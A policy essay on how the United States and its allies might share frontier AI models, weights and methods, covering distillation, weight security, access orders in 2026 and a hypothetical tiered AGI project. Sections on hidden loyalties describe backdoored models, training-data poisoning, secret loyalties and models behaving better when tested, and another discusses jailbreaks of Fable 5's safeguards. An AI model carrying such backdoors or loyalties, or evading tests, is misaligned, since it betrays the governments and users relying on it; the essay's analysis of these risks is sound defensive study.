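Altering the answers doesn't work well either. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports tests of nine versions of this defence on three sets of problems. In 26 of the 27 results, the copying model did at least 93 per cent as well as it did with no defence. In the other, removing the written reasoning from the answers cut the copy's performance on a set of maths problems to 46 per cent of the undefended level. The experiment used a simple attacker and two related models, so other pairs might behave differently. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check an answer.

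The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that go to suspected copiers. According to *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), this can seriously harm the copying model, but only if the supplier alters at least about three-quarters of the answers. Altering half of them made little difference. In a joint project, the supplier would secretly be giving a partner worse answers, and a wrongly suspected partner would have good reason to leave.

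Unlike a company that sells to almost anyone, a joint project would know who its users were, and it could set each member a quota and reserve its best model for a few of them. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which are closed to the general public, though it might have missed some. But a member could still leak without meaning to. SenseTime, another of the seven laboratories, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A member government's contractor could sell records of its conversations with the project's model in the same way.

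### Methods travel with people

A project can keep its weights in secure storage, but much of its know-how is in code, documents, messages and people's memories. RAND, an American research organisation, considers this know-how far harder to contain than weights and has proposed a separate set of five security levels for it.

The most valuable part of a method may be a very short fact, such as which of twenty published ideas works in a large model. The conservative in the NSA's 1989 debate made the same point about codes. A researcher who spends a year in the core's laboratory takes this knowledge home. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who worked on the American atomic bomb and was perhaps the most important Soviet spy on that project. Even loyal researchers will use what they know in their next job. Members that lend staff to the joint project will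 probably learn many of its methods, whatever the rules on documents are.

Every member gains if the others' models are safer, but some safety research is still sensitive to share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain why in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common safety technique, also makes the model more useful. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon can reveal secrets about such weapons. A partner could also hide a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

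Bucknall and colleagues judge two areas to be safer: shared protocols and ways to check that others are keeping to an agreement. They were considering rivals such as the United States and China, so allies could presumably share more. Even rivals have sometimes shared safety methods. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

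### Sorting information by trust

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way to decide such cases. The British and American AI safety institutes, as both were then called, test advanced models for their governments and belong to an international network of similar bodies. For each kind of information, Thurnherr asks whether it includes company secrets or sensitive research, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. The institutes should share the information with the whole network if both answers are no, and withhold it for now if either is yes. Unclear cases need a separate decision.

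| Tier | Default | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share with the network | Standards for testing and for managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Early research results; forecasts; detailed test methods; test results after a model's release |
| "High Trust" | Withhold from the network, perhaps share with one trusted ally | Weights and other company secrets; access to unreleased models, and their test results; reports of cyber attacks on AI companies |

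A test result can move to a less restricted tier over time. Before a model's release, disclosing the result could show competitors what is coming and damage the company's trust in the institute. After the release, the result is much less useful to competitors.

Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and will need frequent revision. A joint project would need to divide the top tier first, because it groups access to an unreleased model with the model's weights, and a supplier can end access but cannot take back weights. The institutes rarely have to choose between sharing access and sharing weights, because companies own the models they test. A joint project would own its models and would face that choice with every new one.

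### Queries or a national copy

Belfield describes two ways for a US-led project to give its members access to a finished model. Users in every member state could send queries directly to the project, which would keep the only copy of the weights. Or the project could transfer the weights securely to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and offer access to users there. The first option is more secure, but the second could be faster and more efficient and would give members more control.

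Belfield compares the second option with a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations in several countries. International inspectors check that nobody diverts the fuel. Similarly, an international AI agency could check that licence holders don't copy the model or adapt it in dangerous ways.

But uranium is easier to account for than model weights. An inspector can detect stolen uranium by weighing what remains, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. Inspectors would have to watch the machines and their connections continuously, or rely on equipment that makes copying very difficult. Belfield makes security a condition of the transfer, so the second option depends on whether such equipment exists.

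### Weights on a partner's soil

As a compromise, the core could put the weights in a member country without handing them over. RAMPART-A, under which states host American equipment for tapping cables, is a precedent. The core's staff could run a guarded data centre in Norway, for example, and Norwegian officials would send it queries and receive answers. Norway would get quick responses and its own reserved machines. But it could seize the building during a quarrel, so the weights would also need protection from the host.

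Special hardware can provide some of this protection. The supplier delivers the weights in encrypted form. A sealed part of the chip proves to the supplier which program it is running, then receives the key. It decrypts the weights internally and releases only the model's answers. If the supplier stops issuing keys, the machine stops working, so a host that seized the building would gain little beyond the chips themselves. However, the host would have physical access to the chips and could attack them for years, so the hardware may delay a theft without preventing it. The host would also depend on the supplier for every new key, much as Ukraine depends on American missile warnings.

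Another protection is to limit how much data can leave the building. If the weights take up W bytes and the connection can carry r bytes a second, copying them takes at least

t = W/r

If each user receives 200 bytes of text a second, a site that serves 10,000 users at once needs an outgoing connection of 2 million bytes a second. A thief who took over the whole connection could send out a two-terabyte model in about 12 days. A site for 100 users needs only a hundredth of that capacity, so the theft would take more than three years. Designs for the most secure sites build the limit on outgoing data into the physical connection, so that it still holds if attackers get past the software. But compressing the weights would shorten these times, and the limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

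It also does little against distillation. In June 2026 Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in ten days at one stage of a campaign by the Chinese firm Zhipu. If each exchange was 10,000 bytes, an invented figure, the small site's connection could carry them all in under five days.

### How secure the weights are now

People in the field usually measure the security of model weights on a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report. The report lists 38 ways of attacking a developer, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report. A company at level 3 can probably keep out criminal gangs. A company at level 5, or SL5, should withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states.

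According to Belfield, no AI company had reached level 3 in 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level by December 2026, based on security reviews described by the Financial Times. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below it. The reviews found that skilled government hackers could probably break into their systems.

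Level 5 is still a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, sets out a first set of requirements. Its 43 controls are meant to protect against leading states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to prepare. A task force of more than 50 people from AI companies, government, data centres and chip suppliers is working on the problem (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

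If the leading companies cannot yet protect their weights from such states at home, a project should hesitate to put copies in several other countries, because each site is another place to attack. Suppose each site had a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year (again an invented figure) and the risks were independent. With ten sites, the chance that at least one would lose them in a given year would be about 18 per cent. Members that insisted on local copies would be exposing the whole project to this risk.

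### What compartments cost

A project could protect its methods by dividing its researchers into teams that can't see each other's work. A spy in one team would learn less, and a member of the project could contribute to one part of the research without learning the rest. luiscosio, who works on SL5, describes labelling everything in a laboratory by how dangerous its loss would be and tying access to the label, much as agencies do with documents.

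This would slow the research, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Belfield reasonably predicts that security at levels 4 and 5 would severely affect hiring and the speed of research, since staff might have to work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and ask permission to travel. Belfield also cites one experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was split between separate sites, but it measured the effect of slow connections between computers, not secrecy between people.

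A simple model at least shows what the answer depends on. Let s be the share of the work that needs another team's results, and d the factor by which compartments lengthen that share. If the project would otherwise take one unit of time, it now takes

T = (1 − s) + s × d

If a fifth of the work depends on other teams and takes three times as long, the whole project takes 1.4 times as long. If half of it does, the project takes twice as long. I expect this share, s, to be high in AI research, because one training run combines many teams' work on data, methods and hardware. The people who put the run together have to see most of it, so they are the people a spy would most want to recruit. The formula also leaves out mistakes that nobody catches. Belfield warns that secrecy can keep people from questioning assumptions, and partly blames it for the false American belief in the 1950s that the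 Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles.

Separation can also benefit research. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends giving each approach to safety its own team, because nobody knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly to discuss their results, and could merge if one approach looked especially promising. This lets the project pursue different ideas, but it protects few secrets. A project could probably restrict access to its most valuable training methods tightly and to safety research much more loosely, because an unnoticed mistake in safety research could harm every member.

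### Hidden loyalties in a supplied model

The customers of Crypto AG could not tell that their cipher machines were weak. A state that relies on another country's model has a similar problem, and the model might do far more than encrypt messages. It could write the state's software, summarise its intelligence and advise its ministers.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish two serious forms of tampering. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something harmful, like writing code that an attacker can break into. A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger and works for someone else's interests whenever it has an opportunity. Backdoors are already feasible. In research that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 planted documents were enough to create one in models of up to 13 billion weights. They judged that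 models were not yet capable enough for sophisticated secret loyalties, but might be soon.

The core faces this risk too, since an outer member that contributes training data could plant those documents. But the supplier can inspect the whole process, and a member with only query access can't. Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of protection, and each requires a different sort of access:

| Protection | How it works | What an outer member would need |
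|---|---|---|
| Secure infrastructure | Access controls and tamper-proof records stop people altering the model unnoticed | Inspectors at the core's sites |
| Data audits | Filters and records show what went into training, and where it came from | The training data, or trusted people who can see it |
| Model audits | Testers look for suspicious answers, or for suspicious patterns inside the weights | Query access for the answers, the weights for the patterns |
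| AI control | Monitors catch and block harmful actions while the model is working | Control over the systems that the model can reach |

Banerjee and Aarne consider all four seriously underdeveloped. Testing answers is the easiest for an outer member to do, but it is also easy to defeat. If a harmful behaviour is triggered by ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possible triggers, so testers are unlikely to find the right one by chance. If the behaviour needs no trigger and appears in one answer in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The tester also has to recognise it, and one biased briefing or faulty line of code can look like an ordinary mistake. A capable model might also behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

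A member that trains its own model on the supplier's answers may not avoid the problem, because habits can pass from one model to another along with abilities. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), small models that learned from a model with a habit of deleting things did the same in an average of 35.5 per cent of tests, against 1.2 per cent in the comparison group. The rate varied from 9 to 60 per cent between training runs, so the effect is hard to predict.

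The checks that would most reassure an outer member require the access that the core most wants to withhold. The core could admit a few cleared inspectors from each member to its sites to examine the weights and training records without taking copies. The inspectors would learn some methods, so the core would have to trust them. Each member would also need to know that the model it uses is the one the inspectors examined. A digital fingerprint of the weights can confirm this if the member controls the hardware that checks it, but a supplier that runs the model on its own machines could show the inspectors one version and serve another.

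## How allies have been given or refused frontier models

Query access can end quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ended it for every ally by ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. The order lasted 18 days. Before and after it, American companies and officials gave some allies more access than others, which provides a short record of graded access to AI.

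### A ranking of countries for chips and weights

The first official attempt to sort countries into circles for AI never came fully into force. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
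|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies and partners | Few limits |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other states under a US arms embargo | Almost none |

The rule also put the first American export controls on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations whose developers had not published the weights. Companies with headquarters in the United States or the top group could obtain such weights without an individual licence, while most others needed one. The control applied to copies of the weights but not to queries sent to the models.

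The top group contained all thirteen of America's partners in the Fourteen Eyes, plus Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Both lists reflect the same long alliances, so officials could have arrived at this one without copying the other. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also matter for making chips, which has little to do with intercepting signals.

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were outside the top group, and the European Commission objected publicly. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

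Nobody therefore knows how well the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked. But the objections to it point to a problem with ranking allies publicly, since Poland could read that it ranked below Spain. The NSA mostly avoided this problem because its deals with third parties are secret.

### The companies choose first

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to partners it had selected. It did this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak for its own cyber model, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A limited release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

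Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) examined Mythos early, while EU bodies reportedly waited. OpenAI separately offered the EU access to its cyber model. Later in the year, the EU's cyber agency reportedly got access to only an older version of Mythos.

Anthropic probably treated Britain and the EU differently because it already knew the British testers and had reason to value their work, not because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and the EU does not. The leading companies had voluntarily let the British institute test their models before release since it opened in 2023. Anthropic was choosing useful partners, much as the NSA did when it offered countries deals for particular missions.

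OpenAI's offer also shows that while companies decide who gets access, an ally that one of them refuses can ask a competitor. Signals intelligence has no real equivalent, because a country that the NSA turns down has no other American agency to ask. If the US government decides who gets access to models, it can cut an ally off from all the American suppliers at the same time.

### The order of 12 June

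Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June. Three days later, the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

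The order made both models the equivalent of American documents marked NOFORN. Access depended on citizenship rather than location, so a British engineer in San Francisco lost it but an American living abroad did not. Some of Anthropic's foreign staff had presumably helped to build the models, so stopping them from sending queries protected few secrets that they did not already know.

The order applied only to foreigners, but to be sure of obeying it, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. An intelligence agency knows the nationality of everyone who uses its databases, but a company that sells to the public usually does not. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Without such controls, a government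 that wants to exclude some foreigners from a public model has to exclude everybody.

### Was the danger serious enough?

The government feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 was supposed to refuse most requests that would help with a cyberattack. A technique that defeats such refusals is called a jailbreak.

Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total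 attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, and the government has not published its own evidence. Officials may have known more than they told the company. They could also restore access to a safe model a few weeks after stopping it, whereas if they left a dangerous one running, attackers could use it to collect flaws in banks' and hospitals' software and would still have them after the model went offline. Anthropic expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. When the government learned of a possible bypass three days after the launch, it had a reasonable case for a short pause while it investigated.

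A pause for foreigners only is harder to justify, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a British one. Filtering by nationality would work better against foreign spies, but a spy agency could use an American's account. The order reduced the danger mainly because Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, a step not requested in the letter.

Anthropic also argued that every current model can be jailbroken in some narrow way, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. Such a process would also let allies predict what might end their access, which they could not do in June.

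### Britain asks for an exemption

Downing Street lobbied the White House to exempt Britain from the Anthropic AI ban, Ingham (2026) reported on 15 June in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. Washington replied that there was "zero chance", according to Stan (2026) in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*.

Britain had a strong claim to access because its institute had helped to test the safeguards and British defenders protect much of the same software as American ones. The NSA also gives GCHQ material that is far more sensitive than a commercial model's answers. The American order barred staff at four of the five Five Eyes cyber agencies from using two of the best advanced models. On 22 June, ten days into the suspension, the heads of all five agencies warned that advanced models were rapidly changing the threat and that everyone had to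 act swiftly (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)).

The United States had a practical reason to refuse. If Anthropic could not tell a British customer from a Chinese one, it could not have exempted the whole British public. But it could easily have identified the staff of the AI Security Institute or GCHQ. Exempting a few named bodies would have added little security risk, and the reports do not explain why Washington did not offer to do so.

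New Zealand and Ukraine could each try to end a cut-off by making concessions to Washington. Britain could not do so in June 2026, because Washington's dispute over the models was with Anthropic, not Britain.

### Two meanings of "trusted partner"

That June, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" in AI (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). The scheme could have created a circle of allied states, but its members would have differed from those of the Five Eyes, because the G7 includes France, Germany, Italy and Japan and leaves out Australia and New Zealand.

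Americans were the first to regain access. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were American companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable for the time being. Lutnick therefore used "trusted partners" differently from the G7 leaders, who meant allied countries.

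The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)). From 1 July, customers around the world could use Fable 5 again through platforms Anthropic controlled (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*).

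An American department and an American company had settled the matter between them. The allies regained access to the model on the same day as everyone else, but without any public promise that access would not be withdrawn again.

### From company lists to government lists

By July the US government had more say in who received new models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI, traces the change to an executive order of 2 June. Under that order, developers voluntarily give the government exclusive access to the most capable models before any other trusted partner. The threshold for inclusion is classified, so an ally may not be able to tell whether the next model will be covered.

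The Next Web reported in July that companies would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners that get cyber models. A White House official denied this and told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts may be partly true. No law required a company to submit its list, but after June each company knew what the government could do if it objected to a list.

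Before the order against Anthropic, OpenAI had begun working with officials on its next release. In late June, at the government's request, it agreed to release the model first to a small group of users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The circles changed several times in less than two years:

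| Date | Who drew the line | Who was inside | Who was outside or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (withdrawn in May) | Commerce Department | The United States and 18 partners | The middle and bottom groups |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Its chosen partners, and British testers | The public and, reportedly, EU bodies |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department | Americans on paper, no customers in practice | All foreign nationals |
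| 26 June 2026 | Commerce Department | Selected American companies, for Mythos 5 | All allies |
| September 2026 | White House and Anthropic | US government and selected American organisations, for Mythos 5.1 | British testers |
| October 2026 | White House | British testers again, reportedly | Other allies' position unclear |

None of these circles matched the Five Eyes. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to an intelligence grouping, since its circle consisted of the Fourteen Eyes countries and five others. In 2026 the inner circle was usually the United States alone. Britain came next, though its position changed from month to month. Canada, Australia and New Zealand do not stand out from other allies in any of these decisions.

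The companies and officials graded only query access. No report shows that a foreign government received the weights of Mythos or Fable. Allies differed in which model they could query, how recent it was, and whether they could test it before the public could use it. These terms are easy to adjust, so Washington could reverse its decisions within weeks, and an ally's access could change with each new model.

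### A promise in August, a refusal in September

The Five Eyes did address the subject as a group in August, when their home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney and committed to working more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". Their statement, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), adds that they discussed which model features might call for more government scrutiny. They had also compared lessons from national exercises in which officials rehearsed an AI emergency.

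The United States signed the Sydney statement, but the commitment is much weaker than the default sharing in the 1946 agreement with Britain. The statement sets no deadline and does not define "timely", so a government could withhold a model for months and still claim to be complying.

Within a month, Britain found that the statement guaranteed little. In September Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos 5.1, for a set of American organisations only, and did not give it to Britain's AI Security Institute. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). President Trump had met Andy Burnham, Keir Starmer's successor as British prime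 minister, in New York two days before the Politico report.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Britain lost only the chance to test those models in advance, but for a time it had no access to Mythos 5.1 at all. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit international partners as quickly as possible.

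A senior American official told Politico that the firms were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But the British institute had tested Fable's safeguards alongside the US government before its June launch, so the official's account is incomplete. The official may have meant the policy since the executive order, or may have been describing a rule that officials hadn't always applied.

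Britain apparently regained access soon afterwards. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, so American companies could again give the institute early access. Officials had not confirmed the report at the time (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). But in December the institute published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released in November. This suggests that early testing resumed.

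### Who gets to repair their systems first

The White House said it made the September request to ensure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). A model that helps defenders find security flaws can also help attackers find them, and the risk of misuse grows with the number of users. Any government would probably want to check its own hospitals and power stations for flaws before allowing wider access.

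The allies' case is that they need time for repairs as well. A simple calculation shows when an American head start would harm them. Let r be the number of days between the US government's first access and the day attackers get the model or one like it. Let w be the number of days an ally has to wait for access, and d the number of days it then needs to find and repair its worst flaws. The ally is exposed for

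E = max(0, w + d − r)

days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers get a similar model after 40 days and that an ally needs 30 days for repairs. If it gets access at the same time as the United States, it finishes with ten days to spare. If it has to wait 14 days, it is exposed for four. If attackers need only 20 days, the same wait lengthens its exposure from 10 days to 24.

The United States could keep its head start without harming allies if it delayed the general release by as long as it made allies wait, because r would then rise with w. Only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so the wait may have done little harm unless a rival had an equally capable model. The request made less sense for the models launched on 22 September, because once customers could use them, withholding them from a British government laboratory did little to keep them from attackers.

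Unrepaired flaws in allied networks can also endanger the United States, because the Five Eyes exchange secrets over shared systems, and American companies and armed forces depend on networks in allied countries. This gives the US government good reason to keep its allies' wait short, even though it has good reason to go first.

### How the allies responded

Britain protested in June through private lobbying, and no one has reported that it withheld anything from the United States in return. It had few good options. Stan says the failed request exposed Britain's dependence on American AI, and Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, asks whether the country is ready to be cut out of the latest technology. In the joining inequality, S, the value of what Britain could have alone, is low because Britain has no model of its own to match Mythos, even though it runs one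 of the world's most capable signals agencies.

Britain's main asset is the AI Security Institute, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government AI body in the world. American companies that stop giving it new models lose a skilled outside tester. That may have helped Britain in October, when the Trump administration changed its mind after about two and a half weeks. Nobody has explained the decision publicly, though, and officials were moving towards more oversight of AI in general that month. On 9 October, Trump's new task force told developers to report security incidents involving their models.

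Allies have also begun to work with one another. On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security. They agreed to share information about the risks and abilities of advanced models, coordinate their tests and explore staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The partnership resembles the European intelligence groups that work without the NSA, but those groups could intercept signals themselves. Britain and Canada can pool their knowledge of other people's models but still depend on others to provide them.

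### The encryption weaknesses of December

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Each company made its discovery separately. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping the methods secret. They said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected.

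The companies had told the US government first. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported. It is not public when Britain was briefed, or whether Canada, Australia, New Zealand or any EU state was briefed before the announcement.

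Here the companies and the government followed the intelligence model more closely than they had with Mythos or Fable, sharing the result widely but the method with only a few people. The public statement works like a tear line, because every country can learn from it to adopt the newer standards without learning how to break the old ones. An ally that can act on the warning loses little by not knowing the method.

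An ally can still lose something by hearing about a weakness late. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness it learns of before other governments could help it read their messages. There is no sign that it used this one. But the governments that bought Crypto AG's machines also had no sign for many years that their messages were being read, and an ally that remembers this will want to know how long Washington knew about the weakness before warning others.

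## A joint AGI project built in circles

In 2026 America's allies depended on models owned by American companies, and the US government could change the terms of access overnight. The members of a joint AGI project would own its models together, and a treaty could settle in advance what each member gets. No such project exists, but there are plans for one.

### Plans with a core of allies

Belfield uses the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The United States leads it, and its allies joined in three tiers, which differ in how much a country pays, how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and how soon it gets aircraft. In the AI version, the members would be the United States and allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The computers would probably be in the United States, with American agencies running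 security. Members would query the finished models or receive licensed national copies. Washington would have the best access and make the decisions, though the others could object or leave.

Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second on security and last on feasibility.

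Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note its author describes as work in progress, proposes as founders the Five Eyes countries, which already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to making advanced chips. The legal model is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation set up in 1964, in which votes depended on investment.

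The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need wider agreement. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Other states could buy shares. Non-members that agreed not to train very large models without permission would get restricted query access, part of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

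At the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something much looser, a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The summit lunch produced no binding commitments. Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, in remarks that Axios confirmed in *New global order* (2026).

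This coalition would share rules, and perhaps access, but nothing suggests that it would share weights or methods. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI said common standards could be a pathway to "continued access to the frontier models". Allies would therefore have a better claim to what American companies sell, without gaining ownership.

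### An illustration with three circles

The following case is an illustration. The countries are real, but their roles, the rules and the events are invented.

| Circle | Members | What they have | What they supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | United States, Britain | The weights, the training methods and everything the other circles have | Most of the money, laboratories and researchers |
| Middle | Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway | Guarded copies of the model, which they can test but not extract; a part in safety research | Chip-making machines and materials, electricity, safety researchers |
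| Outer | Poland, Spain and ten other states | Query access up to a quota; test results | Money, data and specialist testers |

Whoever produces information must consent before it goes to a wider circle. Warnings of danger are an exception, because every member agreed to share them when it joined. The project's director can suspend a member's access at once, but only the board can extend a suspension beyond 14 days. The board has nine seats, one for each member of the inner and middle circles and three for the outer circle. It needs six votes to act.

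In March, researchers in California and London find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The United States and Britain both get the full method because they share by default. Safety researchers in the middle circle learn only what might affect their tests, such as the fact that the new model writes down less of its reasoning. The guarded sites in Canada and Norway receive the finished model in encrypted form. Outer members see its test scores and get larger quotas because the new method has freed some computing power.

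Only the two inner members have to consent to this. They can later withdraw the model, but they cannot make people forget the method. One person who knows it, a Canadian on placement in London, will go home next year. A rival could also guess from the larger quotas that somebody has found a big saving worth looking for. The core could hide this by raising the quotas slowly, but the outer members would then wait longer for the full increase.

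In June a Canadian team testing a guarded copy finds that, despite its safeguards, the model will help a user break into power grid control systems. The team has to report this immediately. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The threshold for reporting should be lower than the one for stopping work, so that leaders have time to react.

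Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used for urgent warnings since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In the illustration, all 18 members learn within an hour that the model can attack power grids and that the director has blocked such requests. The inner and middle circles also get the technical details, once Canada consents. Each outer member gets a list of the flaws in its own grid but no one else's. The board must vote before the blocked function returns. The project can withdraw the function from everyone, including the guarded sites, but the Canadian testers still know how to get past the safeguards.

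The Five Eyes agencies' joint warning of June 2026 described only a trend, which they expected to take months rather than years, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. A warning about a specific unpatched flaw would be much more useful to both defenders and attackers.

In September the project discovers that a contractor in an outer state has used government accounts to collect ten million answers and train its own model on them. The director suspends the accounts that day and tells every member. The inner circle examines the records, and the accused state sees the evidence against it. The board then votes to halve the state's quota until auditors have checked its other accounts. The state still receives warnings of danger, because an unrepaired flaw in its networks could harm its neighbours. Nobody can recover the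 answers, or the copied model if the contractor has already passed it on.

A breach closer to the centre would be worse and harder to punish. If Norway forced open its guarded site, the core could stop sending keys, but it could not get back any weights Norway had already extracted. If a British researcher sold the new training method, a court could jail the researcher, but the other members could hardly expel Britain. The middle circle might threaten to withhold machines or electricity, but doing so would also cut off its own access.

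### What members could bring

Unequal intelligence partnerships have lasted when each member supplied something the core lacked, partial access was useful, breaches did limited damage, and members cared mainly about their own gains. An AGI project would meet these conditions less evenly.

Allies have plenty to contribute, but some of their assets will keep their value longer than others.

| Asset | Where it is | How well it would last as a bargaining chip |
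|---|---|---|
| Machines for making advanced chips | The Netherlands, with suppliers in Germany and Japan | Well, because new factories need new machines and old ones need servicing |
| Chip manufacturing and memory | Taiwan and South Korea | Fairly well, though the United States is subsidising factories at home |
| Electricity and sites | Canada, France, Scandinavia, Australia | Less well, because the core can build elsewhere |
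| Researchers | Britain and Canada, among others | Poorly for a government, because people can move |

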